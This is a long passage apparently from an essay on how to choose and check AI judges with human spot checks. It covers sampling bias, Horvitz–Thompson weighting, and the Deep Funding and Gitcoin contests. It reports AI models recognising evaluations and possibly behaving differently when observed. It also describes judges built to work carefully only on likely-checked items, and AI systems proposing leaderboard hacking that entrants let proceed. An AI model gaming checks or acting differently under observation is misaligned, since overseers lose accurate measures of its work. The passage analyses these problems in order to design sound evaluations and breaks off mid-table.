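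Organisers can also use the spot checks to estimate how often the judges are all wrong together, by counting the items on which every judge contradicts the juror. In the example, the count would be about 15 in 100 checks if jurors never erred. If jurors were right only 75.5% of the time, as on Deep Funding's core projects, it would be about 23, and the judges would be right on about half of those. Second opinions are worth collecting on these items, though they are usually a poor use of jurors' time. A few more answers on each would show whether the judges or the first juror was wrong.

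## When checked items differ from unchecked ones

Every estimate so far has assumed that jurors check a random sample of the list, but in practice they often check something else.

### What a random draw guarantees

Suppose jurors check *n* of *N* items, and each item has the same chance, *n*/*N*, of being checked. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the judge is right on item *i* and 0 if it is wrong. The expected number of right answers in the sample is then the sum of (*n*/*N*) × *c*ᵢ over all *N* items. Dividing by *n* gives the average of *c*ᵢ over all *N* items, which is the judge's true accuracy. The judge's score on the sample is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. This holds for any mix of items, even if the judge is very inaccurate on some kinds.

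If item *i* has its own chance *p*ᵢ of selection, the expected score misses the true accuracy by

covariance of *p*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ / average of *p*ᵢ

The covariance is positive when jurors are more likely to check items that the judge gets right. Uneven selection doesn't bias a judge's score if it is unrelated to the judge's mistakes. Selection that favours easy items doesn't change the ranking if it raises every judge's score by the same amount. But the wrong judge can rank first if selection favours items on which that judge has an advantage.

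### Selection by jurors, organisers and challengers

Verdict lets jurors skip questions they don't feel qualified to answer, and they often do. Suppose half the items are about famous projects and half are about obscure ones, and jurors answer 90% of the first kind they receive and 30% of the second. Three-quarters of the checked items would then be about famous projects.

| | Famous | Obscure | All items | Checked items |
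|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 90% | 60% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Judge Y | 82% | 78% | 80% | 81% |

Judge X is expected to score higher even though it is 5 points worse, and more checks of the same kind won't correct this. Organisers can reduce the problem by recording every skip and sending the skipped item to another juror.

Organisers may prefer to check the most valuable items because mistakes there cost more. This is reasonable if each item's chance of selection is proportional to the money at stake, since the plain score then estimates the share of the money that the judge handles correctly. But checking only the ten largest projects gives no information about the rest.

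A less obvious problem is that checking the most volatile items can bias their prices. Yeung and colleagues note that if checks are random, a project's expected juror rating is the same whether or not jurors check it. But they also propose sending jurors to projects with volatile prices or signs of manipulation. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of having an originality of 0.8 and a 20% chance of being exposed as mostly copied, with an originality of 0.2. Its expected originality is 0.68. If exposure would make the price swing and triple the chance of a check, an honest trader should value the project's originality at only 0.54, because the bet counts only if jurors check the project. The market would then give the project too little credit for its own work.

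Items checked through paid challenges are even less typical of the list, since people challenge answers that look wrong. Suppose a judge answers a million items, and people challenge 200 of its answers. Jurors find that 120 of these are wrong. They also check 100 answers drawn at random from the rest and find that 20 are wrong. Pooling all 300 checks gives an error rate of 47%. But the challenged items make up only 0.02% of the list, so the correct estimate is almost exactly 20%.

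### Weighting checks by their chance of selection

If organisers know each item's chance of selection, they can correct for unequal chances by counting each check 1/*p*ᵢ times. The estimated accuracy is

(1/*N*) × sum of *c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ over the checked items

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. In the skipping example, each obscure item had a third of a famous item's chance of getting an answer, so its check counts three times as much. The expected scores return to 75% for X and 80% for Y, so Y wins. The weighting works only if jurors skip at random within each group. If they skip the hardest obscure projects, the weighted scores will still be too high.

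The cost is a noisier estimate. If *w* is the weight of each check, the checks are worth roughly

(sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

equally weighted ones. In the example, 75 checks with a weight of 1 and 25 with a weight of 3 are worth 75 ordinary checks. A few very large weights do much more damage. If 99 checks have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the whole set is worth about four. Organisers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some bias.

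In Kleros's film experiment, the market's predictions missed Lesaege's ratings by an average of 36 points across four films, three chosen by price and one drawn at random from the other 13. Counting the random film 13 times corrects for the uneven selection and lowers the estimated average error for all 16 films to 22 points, but it also reduces the effective sample size from four films to about one and a half. The film that Lesaege picked himself has to be left out because its chance of being selected is unknown.

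Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being checked, such as posts in a language none of the jurors read. Organisers can only give a range for the judge's accuracy. If 10% of the items had no chance of being checked and the judge is right on 80% of the rest, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 82%.

### Rare items that matter more

A random sample can still favour the wrong judge if some rare mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose 1% of the posts on a forum contain threats of violence, and misjudging one of these does fifty times as much harm as misjudging an ordinary post.

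| | Common items (99%) | Rare items (1%) | All items count equally | Rare items count 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 20% | 94.3% | 69.8% |
| Judge B | 93% | 90% | 93.0% | 92.0% |

Judge A is more accurate by the ordinary measure, but Judge B is far better when errors are weighted by the harm they cause. A random sample of 100 posts contains one threat on average and has a 37% chance of containing none, so it would seldom reveal the difference.

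The remedy is to sample the two groups separately, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. If jurors check 50 common posts and 50 threats, A will get about 10 of the threats right and B about 45. The organisers then combine the two results according to how much each group matters:

(0.99 × accuracy on common items + 50 × 0.01 × accuracy on rare items) / 1.49

Fifty common posts are too few to show that A is 2 points better on them, but this hardly affects the comparison, because that advantage adds only 1.3 points to A's weighted score, while its weakness on threats lowers it by 23.5.

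B is better whenever a rare item matters more than about three times as much as a common one, so the organisers don't need to know that the right multiplier is exactly fifty. They should still choose the multiplier before they see any scores. Otherwise they could pick the winner by adjusting it.

Separate sampling requires a way to find the rare items before jurors read them, and a rough filter is often enough. Suppose a filter flags 5% of a million posts and catches 80% of the threats. Fifty checks drawn from the flagged posts would include about eight threats, compared with half a threat on average if they were drawn from the full list. Jurors should also check some unflagged posts, since the judges may miss the same threats as the filter.

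### Equal scores can hide different judges

Some items don't exist yet when organisers choose the judge. In Yeung and colleagues' design, anyone can add a project to the list by posting a bond, which they lose if the project doesn't rank among the top 128. People will therefore tend to add projects they expect to rank highly, and these may differ from the projects already listed. The old checks give an unbiased score for the old list, but that score may not hold for the new projects.

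Judges with the same score on the old list may still perform very differently on new items. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in earlier AI systems. A method of building models is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Developers can't tell these models apart with the usual test, so arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

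One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, 30% of the population is infected in the first case and only about 5% in the second.

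D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of the models' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. In another test, they built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from the genes of mostly British people. The models performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance on that group had a correlation of only 0.14 with their performance on people from other backgrounds.

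When checks are drawn at random from a fixed list, underspecification doesn't bias the average score on that list, because the unchecked items come from the same list. It matters when the selected judge scores new items, or when a rare group is weighted more heavily than its share of the items. Near-ties are common among AI judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 of them with human graders, and the top twelve had correlations with the human scores between 0.857 and 0.880.

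Organisers can break such ties with extra tests, some of which need no human labels. D'Amour and colleagues describe *contrastive* tests, which change an item in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. If a judge prefers project A when A comes first and project B when B comes first, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

An older experiment is more encouraging about rankings. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the order of the models barely changed. The model that had ranked first fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third, though its score matched the new leader's to one decimal place.

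The way Recht and colleagues selected photographs had a large effect on measured accuracy. They asked at least ten online workers whether each photograph showed the object in question, then built three test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original set when the new photographs matched the originals in how often workers accepted them, but 2 points higher when the set used the photographs workers accepted most often. All three sets had correct labels, so organisers who let jurors answer only the clearest cases could overstate accuracy just as badly.

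In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced much of the fall to a bias introduced by the matching itself, partly because the workers' acceptance rates were noisy. After they remeasured these rates and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why the ranking might stay the same. Every photograph has a difficulty, every AI system has a skill level, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Under this model, a change in difficulty that lowers one judge's accuracy from 82% to 66% lowers another's from 80% to about 63%, so the better judge stays ahead. The model fails when judges have several separate skills, as with Judges A and B on threats of violence.

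### Whether AI judges keep their rankings

Recent studies suggest that a judge chosen on one set of tasks is usually a decent choice for similar tasks, but often not the best one. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this directly. People marked 931 recordings of AI agents using phone apps as successes or failures. The recordings covered six collections of tasks made by different teams. The researchers picked the most accurate of 30 AI judges on five collections and tested it on the sixth.

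The chosen judge ranked between first and ninth on the new collection. On average, it was 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge there, and in the worst case 4.5 points less accurate. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because each collection had only 78 to 220 recordings, and whichever of the 30 judges scores best on so few is partly lucky. Across all the recordings, the average judge was about 7 points behind the best, so choosing a judge on other collections kept most of the benefit over picking one at random.

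Larger changes in the task can reverse which judge is more accurate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared two kinds of reward model, which score answers to train another AI, after both had learned from the same data. On familiar material, the first was right 71% of the time and the second 65%. In new subject areas, the first fell to 62% while the second scored 72%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on its mostly new prompts than on the older RewardBench, though the new test was also meant to be harder. It also found that the top scorer wasn't always the best for training, because a reward model worked better with an AI from the same family.

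A judge can also lead overall and be weak at catching one kind of mistake. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, asked seven AI judges to choose the better of two answers. On 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate at 76%. But when the worse answer had left out an important qualification, Claude was right only 37% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which ranked fifth overall, was right 57% of the time. There were only 30 such pairs, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. On JudgeBench, a separate test with more reasoning, mathematics and coding, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate.

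The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge was right both times. This ability carried over well between the six tests, with an average correlation of 0.87 between the judges' rankings.

If different judges are best at different kinds of items, organisers could use a different judge for each kind. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to predict which of ten judges would be reliable on each item. In deciding whether an answer was supported by its source documents, the system's correlation with human ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge. But the system needed human ratings for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas.

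Having few human checks limits how far organisers can go in choosing a separate judge for each kind of item. Dividing 100 checks among five kinds leaves 20 for each, with a standard error of about 9 points. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judges on biomedical conversations using a tenth of the data, and the result had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. Choosing separate judges is therefore worthwhile only when the judges differ widely between kinds of item, as A and B do.

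### When people write for the judge

Once an AI judge is selected to make decisions, the people it judges have a reason to learn what it favours. Suppose a judge tends to favour long grant applications, and long applications have been better on average. This tendency does little harm while the judges are being compared. After the judge is selected, weak applicants pad their applications, and the tendency starts to cause mistakes. No weighting of the old spot checks can correct for this, because jurors made those checks before the padded applications existed.

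Tests with deliberately misleading items give some idea of how large the effect could be. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the seven judges' results on JudgeBench with their results on JudgeBench-Pro, whose pairs exploit known biases of AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by an average of 11 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 47. When judges had to be right in both orders, Haiku trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2 points on the ordinary pairs and by 19 on the misleading ones. Ordinary applicants would probably do less damage than researchers who set out to fool the judges, but they would have many rounds to learn.

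Fresh checks on recent items can detect whether applicants have learned to exploit the chosen judge. They can also make the other judges look too good, since nobody has yet tried to exploit them. If the organisers switch to the runner-up, applicants will start to study that judge instead. The organisers may do better to keep several good judges and choose one at random for each item after applications close. With five judges, a trick that fools only one of them succeeds a fifth of the time.

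### Checks that a judge can recognise

A judge that can tell which items are checked can do well on those and badly on the rest. Its builder may intend this to save money. Suppose careful work costs one cent per item and the list has a million items. If the builder can narrow the possible checks to 20,000 items, it can do careful work on those for $200 and guess on the rest, instead of spending $10,000 on the whole list.

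AI models may also recognise tests without help from their builders. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. Given one of each, a model rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. At each of three leading companies, the newest model did better than the older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied also differed between test prompts and real ones.

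Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they had reason to think they were being observed. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report that other experiments have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering internal signals linked to recognising tests. Developers can't settle the matter by looking for models that mention being tested, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out.

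Organisers can avoid most of this problem by using real items and choosing the checks late:

1. Every judge submits its answers to the real items, and the organisers lock them.
2. The organisers draw the sample using a public random number that nobody could have known before the deadline.
3. Jurors answer the sampled items without seeing the judges' answers.

Even a judge that spots tests perfectly gains nothing here, because the organisers choose which answers to check only after it has given them. The same procedure works for a judge that answers new items every day. The organisers can store each day's answers and sample from them that night, though some decisions may already have taken effect.

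The procedure doesn't cover dangerous situations that rarely or never arise among real items. Organisers need to design tests for those, and designed items are easier to recognise as tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that some high-stakes tasks alone may give a test away because nobody yet uses AI for them. Writing style can also be a clue. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that conversations written by some AI models looked more like real use than those written by others. Organisers could plant a command in a real grant application instead of having an AI invent a suspicious one.

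### Letting people force a check

Random checks can measure a judge's accuracy well, but they will miss most individual mistakes. To address this, Buterin proposes a challenge mechanism in which anyone can flag an item and force a check at their own risk. Yeung and colleagues expect paid checks to be rare in their version because the threat of one should discourage manipulation.

Suppose a challenger deposits $100, loses it if the juror upholds the judge's answer, and otherwise gets it back plus $100. If jurors are right 75.5% of the time, as on Deep Funding's core projects, challenging a wrong answer earns $51 on average. That may be enough to pay outsiders to look for mistakes.

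However, the same terms encourage bad challenges. A project that would gain $900 from a different answer has a 24.5% chance of getting that answer from a single juror, even if the judge was right. Its challenge is worth about $170 on average, so it should challenge every close decision that goes against it. The deposit would have to be at least $325 with one juror, or about $180 with a majority vote of three, to make this unprofitable. Larger deposits also deter small teams with a good case but little cash.

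Without a reward, challenges mostly correct mistakes that hurt one party badly. A project that the judge underpays by $1,000 has a clear reason to object. If the judge instead overpays a project by $1,000 at the expense of a hundred others, each of them loses $10, and none will risk $100 to get it back. Rewards help, but they also let a judge's builder plant wrong answers for a friend to challenge. Organisers can prevent that by taking the reward out of a deposit from the builder.

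Challenges shouldn't affect the choice of judge, because people will mostly flag the current winner's apparent mistakes, which makes its rivals look better than they are. Organisers should reserve enough juror time for the random checks before they accept any challenges, or a wealthy project could use up the jurors' time by flagging hundreds of items. If successful challenges become more common, a new random sample of recent items would show whether the judge has got worse or people have become better at finding its mistakes.

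## What happened in the trials

The trials so far have involved far fewer than the million decisions Buterin had in mind. Two were rounds of Deep Funding, an attempt to put the whole scheme into practice. In a third contest, entrants only had to forecast an ordinary Gitcoin grant round, but the results are easier to interpret.

| | Deep Funding, 2025 | Deep Funding, 2026 | Grant forecast, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
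| Items | shares of credit for 45 projects | shares for 98 projects, their originality, and shares for 3,677 dependencies | shares of $1.5 million in grants |
| Human labels | about 700 comparisons | about 490 answers at the organisers' last count | the actual result for every project |
| Entries | 30 | no final count published | 11 |
| Scoring rule | squared error in log ratios | mainly the sum of absolute errors | root mean squared error |
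| What divides the money | the winning model | a betting market | Gitcoin's usual process |
| Contest budget | $30,000 in prizes, $20,000 for better designs | $25,000 | $10,000 in prizes |
| Final scores | a few, reported by entrants | none published by late July 2026 | published |

### The first Deep Funding contest

The organisers published 628 of the comparisons from the 2025 trial, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. They used 407 for training and the public leaderboard, leaving about 220 to decide the final ranking. They say they then divided money among the projects using the winning model's shares, although the same post describes the 2026 round as the first time the method distributed money.

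The 407 comparisons covered 47 projects and about 30% of the possible pairs between them, so the checking was not sparse. The trial therefore tested whether judges could predict further comparisons among projects that jurors had already rated, which is much easier than judging projects no juror has looked at.

Gasquez led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any juror answers. With his tool, Arbitron, he gave nine language models two projects at a time, let them search the web and GitHub, and asked which project had contributed more to Ethereum. He turned their 612 comparisons into shares with the same formula that the organisers applied to the jurors' answers. Adding the jurors' comparisons didn't improve his public score.

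This is the most encouraging result from either round. Jurors in 2025 answered without the AI suggestions that Verdict later showed them, so they can't have matched Arbitron by copying it. But leading a leaderboard only means beating the other entries, most of which had very little data to learn from. Gasquez's own attempts to predict the jurors from GitHub statistics failed because they had so little data.

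He also found that anyone could have reached the top three without AI, by choosing the shares that best fit the published comparisons. By then the organisers had added the leaderboard's labels to the training data, so this method was fitting the answers that would be used to score it. A team from Bhutan discovered the contest five hours before the deadline, submitted such a fit and immediately took first place. The team wrote that it knew it had overfitted and was surprised that nobody else seemed to have tried the same method.

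Gasquez says that direct fitting "doesn't generalize at all", which is certainly true for projects that no juror has compared. The evidence is less clear for new comparisons between the same projects. Ash scored 6.46 on the private comparisons and concluded that conservative models, which stay close to a direct fit, had done better there than complicated ones. If the score uses natural logarithms, the typical juror's ratio differed from Ash's by a factor of about 13. That could still be a good result, because some jurors gave extreme multipliers. The organisers' account includes no score for a list with equal shares, so there is no baseline for judging Ash's score.

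At least one entry in the provisional top ten got no points in the final ranking. The entrant, kwachunling, used a graph neural network, which estimates each project's value partly from information about the projects that jurors compared it with. Kwachunling blamed overfitting, which is plausible for a flexible model trained on about 400 noisy comparisons.

The Bhutanese team complained about how the organisers divided the data. Under the rules, the organisers were to split each juror's comparisons equally among the training, public and private sets. After they merged the first two sets, each juror should have had two-thirds of their comparisons in the training data, but one had eight there and two in the test set, and another had about half in each. The team couldn't find any documentation of how the organisers made the split.

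An eight-to-two split could easily happen by chance. If each of ten comparisons has a two-in-three chance of going into the training data, at least eight will land there about 30% of the time. The organisers may have drawn comparisons at random without balancing them by juror. Competitors had no way to check this, but they could have if the organisers had published their procedure and used a public random number.

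The team also noticed that projects with more wins had appeared in more comparisons, although the voting app was supposed to choose them at random. It reasoned that if a project had won often but appeared in few comparisons, some of its losses might be in the hidden set, so the team lowered that project's share. This made its predictions worse, but it shows how competitors can use a pattern in the sampling to guess at hidden labels.

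### Dummy accounts and a betting market

The organisers gave $2,000 each to the five best write-ups, judged on insight rather than model performance. One winner was Omniacs, a team that has entered several of these contests. One prize committee member commented on the team's attempts to game the submission process with dummy accounts, which hadn't directly helped its scores. Another member hesitated to recommend a write-up whose author admitted to "the 'sin' of overfitting on the leaderboard".

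Paying for such admissions is sensible, because competitors who find a weakness will otherwise keep it to themselves. The admission also means that at least one team got around the assumption of one entry per person, in a contest with only 30 entries. The committee doesn't say how many other entrants had more than one account.

Alongside the contest, the organisers ran a betting market in which traders put up more than $10,000. To let people trade at any time, the organisers supplied about $44,000 and got about $38,000 back. They describe the $6,000 loss as the cost of obtaining information, which assumes that the market ended closer to the jurors' answers than it began. The loss is weak evidence for that assumption, since whoever funds such a market generally loses money when trades move prices towards the final result. A direct test would compare the market's opening and closing prices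 with the jurors' answers, and the organisers have the data to do this.

### Searching the leaderboard in 2026

For the 2026 round, the organisers used the winning model from 2025 to choose 80 of 201 candidate projects. They removed 27 by hand because they were inactive or weren't infrastructure. They then added 44 projects from the first trial, plus Deep Funding's own software, for a total of 98.

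This was the first time a judge chosen by the scheme decided on projects outside the contest in which it was chosen. Jurors could have tested its decisions by comparing some of the 121 rejected projects with some of the accepted ones, but the organisers report no such check.

The new contest had three parts, in which competitors predicted the 98 projects' shares, the originality of each project, and how much credit each dependency deserved. Omniacs let ChatGPT and Grok plan its entries. Both models proposed using the leaderboard as a feedback signal and searching step by step from a good public starting point. The team paraphrased this as "it wanted to leaderboard hack a bit, and we didn't stop it." An AI system can therefore arrive at this strategy just from discussing the contest's structure.

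In the first part, the team cut its error from 0.3626 to 0.3263. Almost all of the gain came from an accident. A truncated file left out the shares of the last projects on the list, the scoring system treated them as zero, and the score improved. The team then deliberately set the shares of about 30 projects to zero, which brought the error down to 0.3275. Dozens of further trials, mostly raising the shares of eight language and security projects together, reduced the error by only another 0.0012.

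Omniacs concluded that jurors penalise spreading credit over low-impact projects. But the same result could occur even if jurors thought those projects deserved some credit, because under absolute error, replacing a small share with zero improves the score whenever the jurors' figure is less than half the submitted one. Grok's original list may have given these projects a little too much. If the improved list had been used to distribute money, any of these projects that deserved some would have been worse off.

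In the second part, Omniacs submitted lists that gave every project the same originality value, including all zeros, all ones and all 0.5s. Another entrant describes the contest score in this part as the mean absolute error. If so, the score for a list of zeros is exactly the jurors' average answer, and the scores for a few more constants show roughly how the answers are spread. Omniacs used what it learned to submit 0.76 for every project, and this entry took the lead over every model of software originality on the leaderboard.

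### When the organisers published the answers

On June 3, 2026, about two weeks before the contest closed, the organisers published the jurors' shares for 50 of the 98 projects. Achankun, who had spent months reducing the error from 0.43 to 0.26, copied the 50 published shares and gave the other 48 projects almost nothing. The error fell to about 0.00000000005, which put the entry in first place. Achankun concluded that the jury's own judgments were the best model in such a contest.

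From then on, differences in rounding determined the top places on the leaderboard. Achankun moved from seventh place to first by changing the figure for the 48 other projects from one trillionth to fifty trillionths. The entrant in third place, wizofoz09, had also preserved the ratios between the published shares but used a model to estimate real shares for the remaining projects. The two lists would distribute money very differently, but both received almost perfect scores.

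The organisers then released 171 comparisons, which covered the same 50 projects and nine others. Ash found that jurors had rated three of the nine far more highly than Ash's earlier models had predicted: the programming language Vyper, the coding library Viem and the security tool Aderyn. The first-place list gave all three almost nothing. wizofoz09 thought the direct estimates for Vyper and Viem were implausibly high because they rested on so few comparisons. More juror answers about those projects would have shown who was right.

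In the third part, the organisers published the jurors' weights for the dependencies of three of the 83 projects. Ash soon realised that the leaderboard had been scoring only those three, which accounted for 162 of the 3,677 weights. An earlier model's errors on them averaged 0.4014, almost exactly the 0.4007 on the leaderboard. Anas copied the published weights, reached an error of 0.000000000157 and confirmed that changing the weights for the other 80 projects did not affect the score.

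The scheme assumes that competitors have to judge every item well because any item might count. This was no longer true of the public leaderboard in 2026, because competitors knew which items counted and what the answers were.

Publishing the labels was not in itself a mistake, because the organisers had kept others back for the final score. Holding some back seems to have kept at least some entrants working on the projects without published labels. Ash reviewed the 39 projects without published comparisons one by one, and built weights for all 83 projects in the third part even though only three affected the public score. That work can raise an entrant's final score only if the private labels cover projects outside the published ones, and the organisers haven't said whether they do. They should have taken the leaderboard down when they published the labels, because from then on it measured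 only copying.

### What the published answers revealed about the judges

The published weights let entrants find out where their models had gone wrong. Ash had asked a language model to rate dependencies, wording the question in several ways. The model gave immer, a small library for managing data, a low rating under every wording, so rewording the question had not produced independent judges. Jurors thought immer deserved 11% of the credit that the tool Hardhat passes on. Ash's model also overrated a library in another project, giving it 7% of the credit because it looked important and had few alternatives. Jurors gave that library 0.02%. According to Ash, the project uses it only once, when it first sets up its keys.

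Anas tested Deep Funding's founding idea, that the links between software projects show how much credit each deserves. A standard measure of a project's centrality in the dependency network had a correlation of −0.13 with the jurors' shares, and Anas calls centrality the wrong signal. With about 50 projects, that correlation is too close to zero to show a negative relationship, but it rules out a strong positive one. The jurors gave the most credit to the programs that run Ethereum and the documents that specify it, and hardly any other software formally depends on those.

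After the answers came out, Ash rewrote the instructions to include the reasons for the earlier mistakes and asked the language model to divide the credit directly. The error in the third part fell from 0.360 to 0.075. The improvement may reflect a better way of asking, but it was measured on the same three projects whose answers had shaped the instructions. Ash submitted two versions that treated the other 80 projects differently, and both got the same score.

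### The market that divides the $350,000

In the 2026 round, the betting market, rather than the contest's winner, divides the money. When the organisers posted their update, model builders had traded only about $1,500 in a market that would distribute $350,000. The two leading projects stood at 3.3% and 3.1%, compared with about 1% each if all 98 projects had equal shares.

Ash submitted the market's prices to the contest, and they had an error of 0.388. Ash's best entry before the answers came out had an error of 0.250. Half of each error is the share of the money that would have to move to match the jurors, so the prices misallocated about 19% of the money and Ash's entry about 13%. On $350,000, the difference would be roughly $24,000.

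The comparison is biased in Ash's favour because Ash had tuned the entry on the same leaderboard over many submissions. The market's prices may also have improved as more people traded. The organisers can easily make a fairer comparison by scoring the market's closing prices on the private labels alongside the contest entries. As of late July 2026, more than a month after the contest closed, they had not posted a final ranking in the thread where entrants describe their models. No final allocation or evaluation of the round appears to be public either.

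### A contest with nothing to leak

Gitcoin's 23rd grant round, GG23, avoided most of these problems. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, applications closed on March 31, 2025, and donations opened 36 hours later. During those 36 hours, entrants had to predict how $1.5 million would be divided among the projects. The answers did not exist yet, so nobody could copy them or search a leaderboard for them, and every project eventually had a result.

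Eleven entries arrived in time. Gasquez won with an error of 0.016, followed by Omniacs with 0.0173 and Limonada with 0.018. The worst entry scored 0.034. The technology chief of Pond, the company that ran the contest, estimated that random guessing would score about 0.04.

Random guessing is easy to beat, because guesses that vary from project to project add errors. If the guesses vary as much as the real amounts and are unrelated to them, a score of 0.04 for random guessing implies that giving every project an equal share would score about 0.04/√2, or 0.028. By this rough estimate, the worst entry did worse than equal shares, while the winner predicted about two-thirds of the variation between projects.

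That is a good result, but the task was easier than Deep Funding's. The winning models relied heavily on how projects had done in earlier rounds. They were also predicting what a funding process would pay, which depends partly on popularity, while Deep Funding's judges have to predict what a careful expert would think. The retrospective doesn't compare the models with a list that simply repeats each returning project's share from the previous round, so it doesn't show how much the models added.

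### Why every contest needs a simple baseline

A baseline is an entry that takes almost no work, such as one that assigns equal shares or gives the same answer for every item. The organisers compare its score with the winner's to see how much of the winner's score required skill.

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes reproducible research, ran a challenge to predict whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. In the first round, every team beat random scores, but none beat a baseline that gave every finding the same score.

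The quadratic rule shows how both can happen. Suppose half of the findings replicate. Probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an average squared error of 0.33, while answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A judge that is right on 70% of the findings but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.30, so it beats the random scores and loses to the constant. If the same judge reported 70% confidence each time, it would score 0.21 and beat both, so it loses to the constant only because it is overconfident.

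Getting the general level wrong has the same effect on originality scores. Suppose jurors rate four projects at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A model that puts them in perfect order but rates each one 0.2 too low has an average error of 0.2. Giving all four 0.75 has an average error of 0.1. A similar effect probably helped the constant 0.76 take the lead in 2026. Two entrants published their average originality scores, 0.66 and 0.56.

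In 2026, leaving Verdict's starting weights for dependencies unchanged would have beaten Ash's model and nearly matched Omniacs' result. Anas measured a total error of 1.037 for those weights, which corresponds to a leaderboard score of about 0.346 (lower is better). Ash's model had 22 features and drew on the source code of all 83 projects and more than 500 queries to an AI system, and it scored 0.360. Omniacs reached 0.343 after a long search of the leaderboard.

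Another entrant trained a model to correct the starting weights. Its errors totaled about 1.90 when it was tested on each of the three published projects after training on the other two. If the entrant used the same starting weights as Anas, the corrections nearly doubled the error. The same model scored 0.0175 on the public leaderboard because it had trained on all three projects.

This baseline has an unfair advantage because maintainers may have left many of the weights unchanged out of convenience. Comparing the entries with one another would not have revealed this flaw in the labels.

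Organisers could enter four baselines themselves at almost no cost:

- equal shares, or one constant chosen from the training labels;
- the starting weights, or the result of the previous round;
- shares fitted directly to the published juror answers;
- one commercial model's answers to a plain question.

The last two baselines, a direct fit to the jurors' answers and a plain question to a commercial model, matter most for distilled human judgement. If the direct fit wins, the competitors' AI systems added nothing to the jurors' answers. If the plain question does as well as the winner, the organisers could have saved the prize money. The organisers should submit the baselines before they see any private scores, and announce that they will use the best one unless the winning judge beats it by more than chance would explain. An equal share also has the practical advantage that nobody can change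 it by planting text in a grant application.

### The missing test

None of the published accounts of these trials reports how accurate the winning judge was on a fresh random sample of unchecked items. The private set in 2025 came closest, but its comparisons came from the same collection, covered the same projects, and were made by many of the same jurors. The GG23 retrospective suggests reusing the winning model to estimate what other projects would have received, but does not test it on a later round. In Kleros's film experiment, only one of the five films was chosen at random.

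A basic version of the test would take little of the jurors' time. In 2026, 39 projects had no published comparisons, and they form 741 pairs. The organisers could draw pairs at random and ask jurors which project is more valuable, without showing them any AI suggestions. If jurors are as inconsistent as they were on the core projects in 2025, a judge that picks the better project 80% of the time will match a single juror on about 65% of pairs. Reliably distinguishing that from coin-flipping takes about 85 comparisons, which would take jurors about four hours in total at their 2025 median of 2.8 minutes per comparison.

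Those comparisons would show whether the judge can rank projects it has no labels for. Organisers would need more comparisons to test whether it beats the baselines, because those differences are smaller, and to test the sizes of the shares, which determine how much each project is paid. The trials also don't show whether the projects and funders would consider the resulting division better than equal shares or a committee's decision. Organisers could ask them to choose between the three divisions without saying which is which.

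## Tasks on which people judge badly

Deep Funding scored its judges against jurors' answers because nobody has a separate record of what each project is worth. Other tasks have right answers, but people often get them wrong, such as when they overlook a subtle bug in a program or believe an invented statistic in a grant application. When most jurors would make the same mistake, competitors can learn to predict the mistake.

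### Why the truthful judge loses

Suppose all jurors get the same 10% of yes-or-no items wrong. One judge, the truth-teller, always gives the right answer. Another, the predictor, always gives the answer a juror would give.

The two judges tie on the 90% of items that jurors get right. On the other 10%, the predictor matches the jurors and the truth-teller doesn't. The truth-teller can therefore never win, and it ties only if the sample includes none of the items that jurors get wrong.

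| Checks | Chance of a tie | Truth-teller's chance of winning if a coin toss breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
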